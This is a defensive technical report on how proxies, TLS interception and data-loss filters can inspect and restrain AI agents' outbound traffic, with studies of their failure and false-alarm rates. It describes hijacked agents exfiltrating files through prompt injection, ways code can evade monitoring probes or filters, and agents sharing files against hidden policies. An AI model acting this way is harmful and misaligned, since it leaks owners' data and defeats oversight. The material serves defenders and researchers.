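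Security advisories show that the same kinds of errors still occur. In October 2024, Bitdefender (2024) reported that the HTTPS scanning in its Total Security product accepted certificates that did not state they were meant for servers. On the same day, it disclosed that the product trusted certificates from unauthorized issuers and some self-signed ones. An automatic update fixed the self-signed certificate flaw. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds in *CVE-2023-49567* (2024) that the product accepted certificates based on MD5, a weakness Waked and colleagues had found in eleven appliances six years earlier.

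Bitdefender's 2016 products had passed Durumeric and colleagues' certificate checks. Either the company introduced the errors later or the 2016 tests were too narrow to find them. Either way, passing a short test is weak evidence that a product validates certificates properly.

The 2025 and 2026 advisories for corporate products mostly describe flaws outside the code that inspects outgoing traffic. Fortinet's *ZTNA Server Improper Certificate Validation*, from October 2025, describes a failure to check that a certificate matched the host, in a feature that gives remote staff access to internal applications. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-84393* records another host-matching flaw in Fortinet's products in September 2026, and Viry.cz's *CVE-2026-84393* places it in a portal for the same kind of access. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0248 Prisma Access Agent*, from May 2026, concerns an app for connecting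 to a company network. On Android and ChromeOS, the app could accept a certificate belonging to a different domain.

A flaw that Cisco disclosed in March 2026 does involve TLS decryption, but its effect was that an attacker could make the firewall restart.

These advisories show that companies with long experience of TLS still get certificate validation wrong. They can't show whether inspection products have improved overall, because vendors that look harder for flaws will publish more of them.

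### What carries over to agents

None of these researchers tested a proxy built for AI agents, so anything the results imply about agents is inference.

Agents mostly reach the network through package managers, command-line tools and scripts, so comparing a proxy with a modern browser may overstate the harm the proxy does. Many programs other than browsers handle TLS badly. *Okara* (2026) reports that 8,374 of the 37,349 Android apps analyzed, or 22%, were open to interception by an attacker on the network. The 22% figure doesn't carry over to agents, because they don't use phone apps as their tools. But if one of an agent's tools validates certificates poorly, a proxy that validates them properly would correct the mistake, much as some proxies improved the connections of outdated browsers.

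These tools also have fewer protections to lose than browsers do. Durumeric and colleagues point out that browser makers put several checks, such as their own revocation lists, in the browser itself and not in the TLS libraries that other programs use. A script that never made those checks doesn't become less safe when the proxy omits them too.

The findings about ciphers are probably the most outdated. RC4, export-grade encryption and SSL 3.0 were leftovers that vendors had failed to remove, and a developer who builds a new proxy on a current TLS library is unlikely to enable them. But a developer can still switch off certificate validation to make a test work and forget to switch it back on, or get one of its many rules wrong.

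For an agent, a failure in validation would undermine the allowlist as well as the encryption. The rule "allow files.example.com" protects data only if the server that answers is files.example.com. If the proxy doesn't check the server's identity, an impostor on the network can receive the sales report even though the request complied with every rule. Credential injection makes this worse because the proxy would add the operator's real key to the request it sends to the impostor.

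To exploit this, an attacker must be positioned between the proxy and the server, which is feasible on a public wireless network but much harder inside a cloud provider's data centre. The attackers in the Cowork case needed only to get the agent to read a document. An operator who installs a mediocre proxy to check accounts therefore accepts more risk from a rarer kind of attacker in return for protection against a more common one. That tradeoff may be worthwhile, but a proxy that validates properly avoids the added risk.

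The damage should also be easier to contain than in an office. A company typically installs its root certificate on every employee's computer, so one bad appliance weakens the security of all their browsing, including online banking. An operator can install an agent proxy's root certificate in the sandbox alone, where it affects only the agent's traffic. This advantage disappears if the developer builds the root's private key into a sandbox image and distributes copies, which would repeat the pre-generated key mistake.

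The biggest difference with agents is that the client itself may be working for the attacker. In most of these tests, the client was the potential victim and the attacker was outside. An agent that has followed a malicious instruction is an attacker right next to the proxy. Waked and colleagues considered an intruder with limited access to the appliance, and the seven readable private keys would not have been safe from one. If an agent's proxy runs on the same machine and under the same user account as the agent, the agent may be able to read a key stored that way unless its sandbox blocks access to the file.

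Injected credentials need the same protection, and they can leak in less obvious ways. In October 2025, Squid (2025) disclosed that the proxy failed to remove login credentials when handling errors. The flaw affected versions 3.x through 7.1 and was fixed in 7.2. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62168 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, a script could use it to learn the credentials that a trusted client was sending. A similar flaw could be more serious in a proxy that injects keys the client never had. If an error message repeated the request as the proxy had sent it, the real key would end up in the agent's environment, which credential injection is meant to prevent.

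A proxy's warnings may work differently with an agent. Seven of the appliances that Waked and colleagues tested showed an error page for a bad certificate, and two of those pages let the user continue anyway. The researchers objected that users might not understand the risk. An agent's script might mistake the error page for the content it requested, and an agent operating a browser could choose to continue. Ending the connection with an error that the client can't override would be safer.

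A proxy can also have perfect TLS and still fail to enforce its rules. Fortinet's *Domain fronting protection bypass in explicit web proxy* describes a flaw that let a user bypass the proxy's protection against domain fronting. An office might reasonably consider this a modest problem, since few employees would try to exploit it, but an agent's proxy would be failing at its main job.

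## How can traffic be inspected with less damage to security?

Most flaws in the tested appliances came from how vendors built or configured them, so the developer of an agent's proxy can avoid these flaws. The developer can also decrypt less traffic, or read requests before the agent's software encrypts them.

### What a sound proxy must do

Waked and colleagues list what a prudent interception proxy should do, and they designed their tests around departures from that list.

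- **Validate the real server's certificate fully.** The proxy has to check the issuer, the signatures, the server's name, the dates, revocation, and any limits on what an issuer may sign. Each missing check lets in a particular kind of impostor. If the proxy ignores the name, for example, anyone with a valid certificate for a site of their own can pose as files.example.com.
- **Use TLS settings at least as strong as the client's.** Otherwise the proxy reopens attacks that the client's own software had closed. The researchers also want the proxy to show the client the TLS version and key length that the real server used, so that a client can still refuse a weak connection. An agent's command-line tools may be less strict than a browser, so the proxy should refuse weak servers itself.
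- **Generate a unique root key for each installation.** Three of the tested appliances shipped with a shared key, which defeats even perfect certificate validation.
- **Protect that key.** To prevent theft, only the machine's administrator account should be able to read it, and the agent's code must not run under that account.
- **Reject outside certificates signed by the proxy's own root.** That root should vouch only for certificates the proxy makes for its own clients. If a server on the internet presents one, someone else probably has the key. A proxy that accepts it, as four of the 13 appliances did, lets the thief deceive the proxy as well as its clients.
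- **Keep the list of trusted roots current.** Browser makers drop issuers they no longer trust, but a proxy with an old list goes on accepting them. Every appliance trusted at least one root that a major browser or operating-system maker had rejected. One trusted a root with a 512-bit key, which an attacker could break and use to forge certificates.

The TLS software needs updating too. According to slides by Stanger (2026), a US executive order requires support for TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030, and earlier versions will not get post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attack by quantum computers. If a proxy uses only TLS 1.2 with the server, the traffic will lack that protection even when the client and server both support it.

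Even a proxy that follows all these rules gathers readable traffic in one place. The US National Security Agency warned in its 2019 advisory that an adversary could attack that one device instead of every place where the data is stored. It recommended decrypting traffic only as authorised and keeping the decrypted copy on an isolated part of the network. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) encouraged administrators to apply the guidance.

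The NSA also recommended inspecting traffic only once. When traffic passes through two proxies, only the outer one receives the real server's certificate. An agent in an office could easily be behind two, a proxy in its sandbox and a company gateway beyond it. The sandbox proxy would have to trust the gateway's root certificate, and however carefully it validated certificates, it would be checking only ones the gateway had issued. To avoid this, the company could exempt the agent's traffic from decryption at the gateway.

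### What NIST recommends for TLS 1.3

Under TLS 1.2, a company could often read traffic to its own servers without a proxy, because one common method of key exchange allowed anyone with the server's private key to decrypt recorded traffic. TLS 1.3 dropped that method to guarantee forward secrecy, meaning that a stolen server key does not expose past connections. The change also disabled monitoring tools that relied on the key.

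An early response was Enterprise Transport Security, a variant of TLS 1.3 promoted by a banking group. Its servers reuse a key that monitoring tools also hold. Critics objected to the loss of forward secrecy, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged people not to use it. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot think the criticism was partly misdirected, because connections from outside clients still use ordinary TLS until they reach the edge of the company's network.

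In September 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published the final version of a guide by Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) on restoring this visibility. NIST's *Build Implementation*, a chapter of the web version, describes three approaches:

1. A central platform gives the server a key pair to reuse for a limited period. A decryption tool with the same key pair can read all connections made in that period.
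2. Software on the server copies the key of each new connection and sends it to the decryption tool. This preserves forward secrecy, but the number of keys to store grows with the traffic.
3. A middlebox splits each connection in two. It holds the servers' real certificates and private keys, so it doesn't have to make certificates of its own.

All three are designed for servers that the company runs. NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* covers only exchanges within an enterprise. An agent's traffic mostly goes to other companies' servers, whose owners have little reason to hand over keys.

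The guide's rules for protecting keys are easier to reuse. In NIST's demonstrations, the central platform encrypted stored keys with a master key managed by a dedicated hardware device, and components exchanged keys only over a separate, restricted network. Another chapter, *Risk and Compliance Management*, adds that only processes with an approved need should have access to stored session keys. Similar limits make sense for an agent's proxy, particularly if it also holds real service credentials to inject into the agent's requests.

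### Decrypting only the traffic that needs checking

After the Cowork leak, Anthropic added a proxy that decrypts only traffic to its own API. Enterprise gateways often decrypt far more. In the usual setup described by Waked and colleagues, the client receives every HTTPS page under the proxy's certificate, and a gateway can also be set to intercept encrypted email.

Narrow interception limits the damage from a bad proxy. If Cowork's proxy failed to validate certificates, an impostor could exploit the mistake only on connections to Anthropic's API. Downloads from a package registry, for example, would still have whatever protection the agent's own tools provide. An intruder would also have less decrypted traffic to collect, and programs that pin another site's key would continue to work. A proxy with a single destination could also accept only certificates from the issuer that the service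 uses, whereas a gateway for the whole web has to accept hundreds of issuers.

The proxy's signing key still needs full protection. Someone who steals the key can impersonate even sites the proxy never decrypts, unless the root certificate is limited to particular domains and the client enforces that limit.

The main drawback is that the proxy doesn't inspect traffic to other domains on the allowlist. An operator has to identify every allowed domain where a stranger could have an account, and missing one leaves a route like Cowork's open. For cloud storage, the operator can allow exact hostnames instead of decrypting traffic. But an agent that uses a code-hosting site, a document service and several APIs may need decryption for all of them, so its proxy would inspect a much wider range of traffic than Anthropic's does.

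Anthropic put its proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine because requests from that machine's session can be identified only there. This puts the proxy close to the code it is meant to restrain. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine operate from outside it, so they would keep working even if the agent gained full control inside it. The proxy runs inside, so it is unlikely to be as robust.

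### Reading a request before encryption

Some engineers would rather not have a proxy decrypt anything. In early 2024, Preuß Mattsson argued on the TLS standards mailing list, in response to a draft of NIST's guide, that any need for visibility should be met within the endpoints. He wanted such access to be authenticated and to expose as little data as possible.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Connection Escrow*, applies a similar idea to AI agents that run in containers, which are isolated environments on a shared Linux machine. The system works in two stages. The first decides whether to allow a connection:

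1. A program in the agent's container tries to open a connection. A small program in the kernel, the core of the operating system, records where the connection was going and redirects it to a local interceptor. Nothing has yet reached the destination.
2. The interceptor identifies the process and container responsible. It also reads the first bytes, which for TLS normally include the server's name, and sends these details to a verifier in a separate container.
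3. The verifier returns a signed decision that is valid once, for that connection and destination only. If it approves before a deadline, the interceptor connects to the server. Otherwise the interceptor resets the connection.

The second stage checks what the agent sends:

4. The interceptor forwards the TLS handshake unchanged, so the agent's software receives the real server's certificate and validates it as usual.
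5. To send data, the program calls a function in its TLS library. A probe on that function copies the text just before the library encrypts it.
6. The interceptor holds the resulting encrypted records until a classifier has scored the text. If the classifier approves, the interceptor releases them. If it objects, or if no text arrives in time, the interceptor resets the connection and the records never leave the machine.

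The connection therefore stays encrypted all the way from the agent to the server, and the interceptor never has the key. There is no proxy root certificate to steal and no second TLS client that might skip a check.

Gopalakrishna's first version of the content check read only the first record on a connection, so a harmful request could pass unchecked if it followed a harmless one. The current version scores every write. Since one write can produce several encrypted records, the interceptor counts bytes to find where each write ends.

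Gopalakrishna tested both versions on three agents that used different TLS software. The current version blocked the harmful request on all three, while the first version let it through each time. In another test, one process had two connections open at once, and the system stopped the harmful request on one without disturbing the other.

#### Delay

The published delays are for the first stage only:

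| Test | Median delay | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One connection at a time, on one machine | 4.3 ms | 6.8 ms |
| 16 agents at once, on one machine | 31.5 ms | 47.9 ms |
| Six containers on a small cluster, 600 connections in all | 18 ms | 38 ms |

These delays are small for an agent whose tool calls often take hundreds of milliseconds. Applying the policy took only 24 microseconds, and identifying the process and communicating with the verifier took most of the rest. Gopalakrishna does not report the delay from the content check, which has to run a classifier on every write and could take much longer if the classifier were a large model.

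#### Coverage and limits

The content check works with OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, and with the TLS software built into programs written in Go. Rustls, another TLS library, would need its own probe. The system handles only IPv4, the older of the two internet addressing schemes. Gopalakrishna demonstrated the content check only with TLS 1.2 on one machine. The classifier is a simple placeholder, so the tests don't show how well the system would recognise sensitive data in real requests.

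Checks on accounts have two further limits. The probe copies at most 16 KiB of each write, so the classifier may receive only the start of a large upload. A credential usually comes early, in the headers, but HTTP/2, a common version of the web protocol, compresses them, so the classifier would need a decoder to find the credential. The system also can't inject credentials, because it only approves or refuses what a program sends and doesn't rewrite requests.

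The probe's most serious limit is that it runs inside a process the attacker may control. Gopalakrishna says the content check can protect against hostile text that an honest agent has read, but not against hostile code. Software that does its own encryption normally loses its TLS connection, because the probe captures no text. But code written to evade the probe could give it one text and send another. NIST similarly objects to relying on endpoint security, because sophisticated attackers often start by disabling or evading the tools on the computer they have broken into.

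An injected agent could cross that line. The probe will probably see the request if the agent uploads files with an ordinary command-line tool, but it may not if the agent runs a program the attacker supplied. An intercepting proxy doesn't have this weakness, because it reads the bytes it is about to forward.

The first stage is stronger, because it runs in the kernel, where the agent's code can't alter it. In a comparison on the cluster, a program bypassed an ordinary proxy by opening its own connection, but Connection Escrow stopped it. However, that proxy handled only the traffic that programs sent to it. A sandbox whose only way out is through a proxy, such as Claude Code's on Linux, would also have stopped the program.

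Connection Escrow's interceptor has no keys, but the system still collects the text of every request it checks, so the NSA's concern about gathering readable data in one place still applies. The system also runs with broad privileges on the host machine, so an intruder who took over that machine could read the same data or turn the checks off.

### Other ways to avoid a decrypting proxy

Some browsers can write their session keys to a file, so that another program can decrypt the traffic while the original connection stays intact. Researchers have extended this to send keys to a middlebox, and commercial products recover keys from a virtual machine's memory. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot note that few applications support the key file and that malware could misuse it. An agent's operator controls the sandbox, so this is easier to set up there than on employees' own devices. However,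 a program supplied by an attacker doesn't have to record its keys.

Several of the other proposals in their survey would leave gaps if the client were working for an attacker:

- A 2012 draft would have the proxy pass the real server's certificate to the client, so that the client could check it. Nothing ties that certificate to the proxy's connection with the server, so the client still has to trust the proxy.
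- A 2018 draft for TLS 1.3 lets a server share connection secrets with an approved monitor, but only if the client agrees. A malicious client can simply decline.
- TLS-RaR, a design for household and other connected devices, releases a connection's keys after the connection ends. An auditor could then discover a leak, but too late to prevent it.

Other designs would change TLS so that a middlebox could read only part of a request, such as the path, or could read a request but not alter it. Partial reading would suit an account check, which needs the credential but not the attached file. But many of these designs need changes at both ends, and the survey predicts little support for proposals that need both sides to cooperate. A service that wanted to help could probably do so more simply by checking which accounts a network may use.

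Most tools built for agents provide only part of what is needed. According to Gopalakrishna, AgentSight reads an agent's text at the TLS library, as Connection Escrow does, but only observes it. NVIDIA's OpenShell identifies which program makes a connection and sends its traffic through a proxy, but it approves destinations rather than individual connections.

### Should an operator build its own proxy?

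Anthropic advises developers to be wary of custom components. Its custom allowlist proxy failed in Cowork, and in Claude Code researchers reported three vulnerabilities in custom code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a folder. The standard isolation tools held up across Anthropic's products. Anthropic says this is because they have withstood far more attacks than anything a single company builds for itself.

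But a mature proxy enforcing the same destination rule would also have let the Cowork upload through. Anthropic fixed the problem with another custom proxy, because a general-purpose product cannot identify which credential belongs to a particular Cowork session unless someone supplies that information.

A TLS proxy's age is also a poor guide to its quality, as the appliance tests showed. Researchers look hard for ways to escape a virtual machine because containment is its purpose, but a skipped certificate check in a proxy is much easier to overlook.

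A developer can still keep the custom part small. A maintained TLS library can handle encryption and certificate validation, so the new code only has to compare the request's credential with the approved one and refuse the request if they don't match. The open-source proxy Envoy, for example, can support this division by holding a request while an outside service decides whether to allow it, and it can refuse the request if the service doesn't answer. An error in the custom code could still let the wrong account through, but it would be less likely to weaken the encryption.

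Connection Escrow requires operators to put more trust in new code. One independent researcher wrote its code, about 2,150 lines, and the evidence that it works comes from the researcher's own tests. It passed all 36 checks in its main test suite, which covers the decision to open a connection. The content check has already needed one redesign and has had less testing, so an operator would have good reason to want an outside review before replacing a proxy with Connection Escrow.

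## How well does content inspection catch data on its way out?

A proxy that can read a request must still determine whether its contents may leave. DLP products do this fairly well when someone accidentally sends a confidential file in its ordinary form, but much worse when someone deliberately tries to get the file past them. Real leaks are also so rare compared with ordinary requests that even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms.

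### What each technique needs to know in advance

*Data Leakage Prevention* (Luft, 2009) divides the work of a DLP product into identifying sensitive data, monitoring the channels it could leave through, and reacting when it turns up in one. An intercepting proxy handles the monitoring for an agent's web traffic. Identification is harder, and every technique for it requires the operator to supply something beforehand.

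The most common technique is to search for a pattern that describes the form of the data, such as the sixteen digits of a typical card number. The operator needs to know only what the data looks like. But pattern matching doesn't account for context, and Luft blames this for a high rate of false positives. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), an account of a payments company's gateway to outside language models, points out that whether a number is sensitive can depend on the sentence it appears in. A dictionary of sensitive terms is used similarly, to score a text by the words it contains.

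Patterns suit passwords and API keys better, because many keys have a fixed format. Detectors often also measure entropy, or randomness, because generated keys look more random than ordinary words. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) combined patterns, entropy and the names of data fields to find credentials in live web traffic. On a benchmark of 198 values that real production systems had exposed to browsers, the tool found 79.8% of the credentials (its recall), and 86.8% of its reports were correct (its precision). The tool inspects what websites send to browsers, so these figures are only a rough guide to traffic going the other way.

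Fingerprinting requires the sensitive documents themselves. The product computes a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, for each protected file and compares it with the hash of any file being sent out. This works on any type of file and produces few false positives, but even a small edit changes the hash. Partial matching can handle edits. *Root causes, ongoing difficulties, proactive prevention techniques, and emerging trends* (2023) describes one version, which breaks texts into short pieces called shingles and scores how many pieces two texts share. A fingerprint of the sales report would therefore catch a copied page but would probably miss a summary in which an agent had put the same figures into new sentences.

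A trained classifier needs examples of sensitive and harmless documents. Luft compares it to a spam filter, which flags some legitimate messages and misses some spam. According to *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), commercial products from Symantec, Microsoft and Nightfall now combine pattern matching, classifiers and cloud analysis. Cloud analysis may require a company to send confidential documents to a third party for classification. The paper proposes using a language model that runs on the company's own hardware instead.

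The newest technique is to give a general language model a policy in ordinary prose that describes what the organisation considers sensitive. The organisation doesn't need to collect training examples, but it has to think of everything the policy should cover.

#### Facts that are not in the text

All of these techniques examine content, but sometimes the content doesn't show whether it may be shared. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder, named "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may read. The assistant has no way to see this restriction, so it shares the file.

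Wu and Gong built 60 cases of this kind and 60 similar but permitted ones, and ran five models on all of them. None of the cases involved an attacker. The models broke the hidden policy in 95% of the risky cases. They then applied a simple DLP filter, based on patterns and keywords, to the recorded sessions. When the filter blocked something, it was right 96% of the time, but it caught only 40% of the violations.

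The authors warn that their filter doesn't represent commercial DLP, which can draw on a company's records about its documents and staff. A second system that had complete information about the fictional company's people, files and rules classified 93.0% of the sessions correctly, compared with 68.8% for the filter, but few real companies have records that complete.

#### What happens after a match

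A filter that finds sensitive data doesn't have to block the request. The payments company's gateway can also mask the sensitive parts, or replace each value with a realistic substitute and restore the original in the model's answer. Its operators say detection is probabilistic and that DLP only reduces exposure. Masking works for a question to a language model because the question usually still makes sense without the card number. It would ruin a spreadsheet that the agent is supposed to deliver intact, so a proxy that handles file uploads will more often have to choose between allowing and blocking.

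### What tests of commercial products found

Luft tested two early data loss prevention products in 2009, mainly to see whether they stopped employees from copying sensitive files to USB drives. Both recognised a forbidden word in a plain text file but missed it when a file was in a slightly unusual form, and one monitored only part of an external drive. Luft concluded that the products couldn't be relied on even to prevent accidental leaks, which was their main purpose. One of them also sent its reports, including the blocked files, to a central server without checking the server's certificate, so an attacker on the local network could have collected the files the product had flagged as sensitive.

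In 2015 a Swiss research team published a more systematic test of leaks through web traffic. The team installed products from three major vendors on a workstation and set each one to block any document that contained an email address or either of two made-up keywords. The researchers then tried to upload matching documents in several common formats, some of them compressed, and to paste matching text into web forms. They considered three kinds of threat: a person browsing normally, a malicious employee who could use only the browser, and malware with full control of the computer.

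All three products could stop an accidental file upload made in the usual way, though with gaps for some file formats. One ignored pasted text completely. None of them could stop a malicious employee or malware.

The products failed because some inspected data only after the browser could have changed its form, and one monitored only certain programs. The researchers thought that vendors could deal with the malicious employee by checking files and copied text before they reached the browser. For malware, they found no sufficient combination of controls. But malware on the workstation at least can't turn off a check on the network, and the records from that check help investigators afterwards.

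Some of these products had earned high ratings in trade magazines, whose reviewers didn't specify what kind of attacker they had in mind. One vendor falsely stated that its product dealt with insiders and malware. Only one of the three was open about the limitation.

These products are now more than a decade old, so the results can't be carried over to current ones. Independent tests since then seem to be scarce. AIMultiple, a commercial site that reviews products for buyers, reports that the DLP tools it tried covered the main channels, such as email and removable drives, but that classifying data accurately remained difficult. That is thin evidence. The 2015 test's method is still useful because it assessed accidents and attacks separately, and a single score for "leaks blocked" would have hidden the difference between them.

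### A language model with a written policy

*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested a written policy on the prompts that developers send to coding agents. The 106-line policy defines eight categories, such as login secrets and confidential customer data, gives rules for allowing a prompt, blocking it or sending it for review, and includes 12 examples. A language model reads the policy and the prompt and returns a decision. If the model takes too long or gives an unusable answer, the system blocks the prompt.

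The team generated 2,000 prompts, mostly in English and Korean, and kept variants of the same template from appearing in both the development and test sets. They registered their statistical tests in advance, froze the policy, and ran it once on the 927 prompts of the final test set:

- It stopped 355 of the 368 sensitive prompts, or 96.5%, counting those it sent for review. The team's target was more than 90%.
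- It wrongly stopped 17 of the 559 harmless ones, or 3.0%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.9% to 4.8%, just inside the target of 5%.

The policy mattered a great deal. With only a one-line instruction to classify each prompt, the same model stopped 60.1% of the sensitive ones. The choice of model mattered too. The abstract gives a range of 86.4–96.5% for the same policy across four models, but the detailed results also show that Llama 3.1 8B stopped only 64.1% and wrongly stopped 14.7% of harmless prompts.

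Five of the 13 missed prompts mentioned a credential without containing it, and four contained confidential business data that nobody had marked as such. Of the 17 false alarms, seven were about handling credentials safely, such as how to replace old API keys.

These are good results for a policy that took about 15 minutes to refine, but they probably overstate how well the method would prevent leaks. The prompts are synthetic. More than a quarter of the sensitive ones in the full dataset are labelled as attempts to manipulate the classifier, and catching those is a different task from recognising confidential data. The team didn't test the system against an attacker who knew the policy and adapted to it. PolicyGuard checks what a user sends to the model, but an exfiltrated file leaves in a later request from the agent.

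The proxy that Joos and Pradel built is closer to what an operator would need. It submits each outgoing request's method, address and body for a decision, and forwards only the requests that the policy allows. Speed could be a problem if a language model had to judge every request. At PolicyGuard's median delay of 0.67 seconds, a task with 100 requests would take about a minute longer. Joos and Pradel's system caches policies, which should help when requests are similar.

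### Why an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms

In PolicyGuard's final test, 40% of the prompts were sensitive. Almost all of an agent's real requests are harmless, so at the same error rates, a larger share of alarms would be false.

As a made-up example, suppose a company's agents send 1,000,000 requests, 10 of which are leaks, and a filter catches 99% of leaks. If the filter also flags 1% of the harmless requests, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If it flags 0.01% of them, it raises about 100 false alarms, and about one alarm in 11 is real.

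In general, if a share $p$ of requests are leaks, and the filter flags a share $r$ of the leaks and a share $f$ of the harmless requests, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

When leaks are this rare, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, $f$. Catching all 10 leaks would hardly change that share. For half of the alarms to be real, $f$ would have to fall to about 0.001%, which is also the share of requests that are leaks.

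*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that misbehave, includes the same calculation with measured rates. In its test set, 8.1% of cases involved a rogue agent. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of these and flagged 5.6% of the harmless cases, so 60% of its alerts were real. A pattern-based guard caught 86% but flagged 78% of the harmless cases, so only 9% of its alerts were real.

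The table applies detection rates from three of these studies to the invented traffic. The false-positive rate for Wu and Gong's filter is calculated from their published counts.

| Detector | Violations caught | Harmless cases flagged | Real alarms in the test | Real alarms with 10 leaks per 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy filter (Park and colleagues) | 96.5% | 3.0% | 95% | 1 in 3,100 |
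| Keyword filter (Wu and Gong) | 40% | 1.7% | 96% | 1 in 4,200 |
| Language-model judge (*StepShield*) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 1 in 5,900 |
| Pattern guard (*StepShield*) | 86% | 78% | 9% | 1 in 91,000 |

The detectors look for different things, so the last column can't be used to rank them. It does show that a precision of 95% or 96% means little unless you know the share of violations in the test. That share is high in every benchmark here. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) simulates a company with one negligent, one disgruntled and one malicious insider, and only 106 of its 2,904 records point to any of them. Relevant records are rare enough there that detectors which react to single signals raise too many false alarms, but their share is still more than 3,000 times higher than in the invented traffic.

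An operator also can't assume that a false-positive rate measured on one kind of text holds for another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates detectors for prompt injection, not DLP, but the problem is likely to be similar. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless outputs from agents' tools in one benchmark and 66.9% in another.

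If the proxy blocks requests automatically, each false alarm interrupts the agent's work. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a task with 100 requests has a 63% chance of having at least one wrongly blocked, if errors are independent. In practice errors tend to cluster, so some tasks would fail constantly while others ran without trouble.

### Alerts in production at Uber

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection system that had run at Uber for more than ten months. The system monitors coding agents on over 7,200 of the company's computers and processes more than 10,000 sessions a day. It reads the agents' local logs, which include the user's prompt, the model's reasoning and every tool call. A language model screens each session and passes any that isn't clearly harmless to a second model, which investigates using the tools' source code, known attack methods and company policies.

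Some sessions go on to human analysts, who labelled these alerts as follows:

- 34% were true positives, most often exposed credentials.
- 17% were true positives but not malicious, mainly because Uber's own security staff were testing its defences.
- 49% were false positives, largely from complicated sessions such as the analysis of a big codebase.

About half of the alerts were therefore correct about what had happened, far better than one in 1,000. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic, because ADR evaluates whole sessions and looks for many problems besides leaks, and exposed credentials turned out to be fairly common. Its second stage also removes many false alarms before a person sees them. The team says many of the "false positives" were complicated sessions that the system escalated as a precaution. The percentages don't measure how many incidents ADR missed.

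ADR did better on the team's own benchmark, where it caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks would still have about a 7% chance of raising no false alarms on 260 of them, so a test of this size can't show that the false-positive rate is anywhere near as low as 0.01%.

Li and colleagues considered monitoring the network instead, but decided that a gateway would capture too little. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize a support ticket, and the agent then reads the user's login keys and makes a web request. Someone who can see the whole session will immediately find this suspicious, but a proxy receives only the web request. However, ADR collects its logs once an hour, so it often finds a leak only after the data has gone. A proxy can hold a request while it checks whether to allow it.

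### What decrypted traffic adds

*ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an intercepting proxy to find malicious tools. Agents often get their tools from outside developers, and a tool can do its advertised job while secretly doing something else. The team planted attack code in copies of real tools, leaving their descriptions and normal outputs unchanged. For each tool call, a small language model then used a log of the network activity during the call to classify the tool as harmless or malicious.

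The text of the tools' inputs and outputs revealed almost nothing. From that text alone, GPT-5.2 achieved an F1 score of 0.027, where F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. ShieldNet, with the decrypted traffic, scored 0.998 and flagged 2.2% of harmless tools.

Removing decryption raised the false-positive rate from 2.2% to 89.6%, because the model misclassified ordinary encrypted traffic as exfiltration. It still caught most attacks, and its F1 score fell only to 0.977 because nearly all of the test cases were attacks. Another detector in the comparison flagged every harmless tool and still scored 0.974, which implies that about 95% of the cases were malicious. Most tools on a real network are presumably harmless, so a detector that flags nine out of ten harmless ones would be useless there.

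ShieldNet's near-perfect score may be partly an artefact of the experiment. The researchers made each malicious tool send a small extra signal, such as a ping, to confirm that an attack had run. An example trace in their paper still contains pings, so the model may have learned to recognise the signal. That can't be the whole explanation, because false positives rose without decryption even though the pings would still have been visible.

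The experiment concerned malicious tools, so it doesn't measure how well a filter recognises confidential content. It does suggest that decryption can be worthwhile because it reduces false alarms about harmless traffic. ShieldNet made a normal session about 21% longer.

### Is a hijacked agent more like a careless employee or a thief?

The 2015 test found that DLP could stop many accidental leaks but not attacks, so its value for agents depends on whether a hijacked agent's leaks look more like accidents or attacks.

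An agent that follows an attacker's instructions is working for someone who wants the data and may know that outgoing traffic is filtered. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call this a "hijacked authorized agent" and study it on the shared supercomputers that researchers use. Such an agent has a real user's credentials and permissions, so it has legitimate access to the files and passes every identity check. A malicious employee is hard to stop for the same reason.

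The researchers compared several defences on four types of attack. A network DLP filter detected two of the four. Their own system detected all four, but it needed more than declared limits on files, destinations, tools and the amount of data sent. It also had to compare activity across agents to catch a coordinated attack, and look for known injection patterns to catch an attack through a compromised tool. The researchers built the DLP filter too, and four attacks is a small sample. The filter couldn't read encrypted traffic to approved services, so one behind an intercepting proxy might have done better.

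A hijacked coding agent is more dangerous than a typical malicious employee in that it can program. The Swiss researchers noted that an employee might need programming skills to get data past the filters. Writing a short program to change a file's form also looks like ordinary work for a coding agent.

The comparison is imperfect because the attacker usually has to write the instructions in advance, without knowing how the operator's filter works. Each extra step also gives the model another chance to detect the attack, and Claude began to refuse Rehberger's attack when the planted text contained a visible key. Some attackers will therefore send files undisguised, which a content filter can recognise.

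Recognising the file may not be enough to stop a leak. Suppose the agent uploads the confidential sales report to files.example.com twice, once to its operator's account and once to an attacker's. A filter that looks only at content has to block the legitimate upload or allow the theft. Checking only the domain is no better because, as Singh and Srinivasa (2026) write in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, "destination authorization is not payload authorization".

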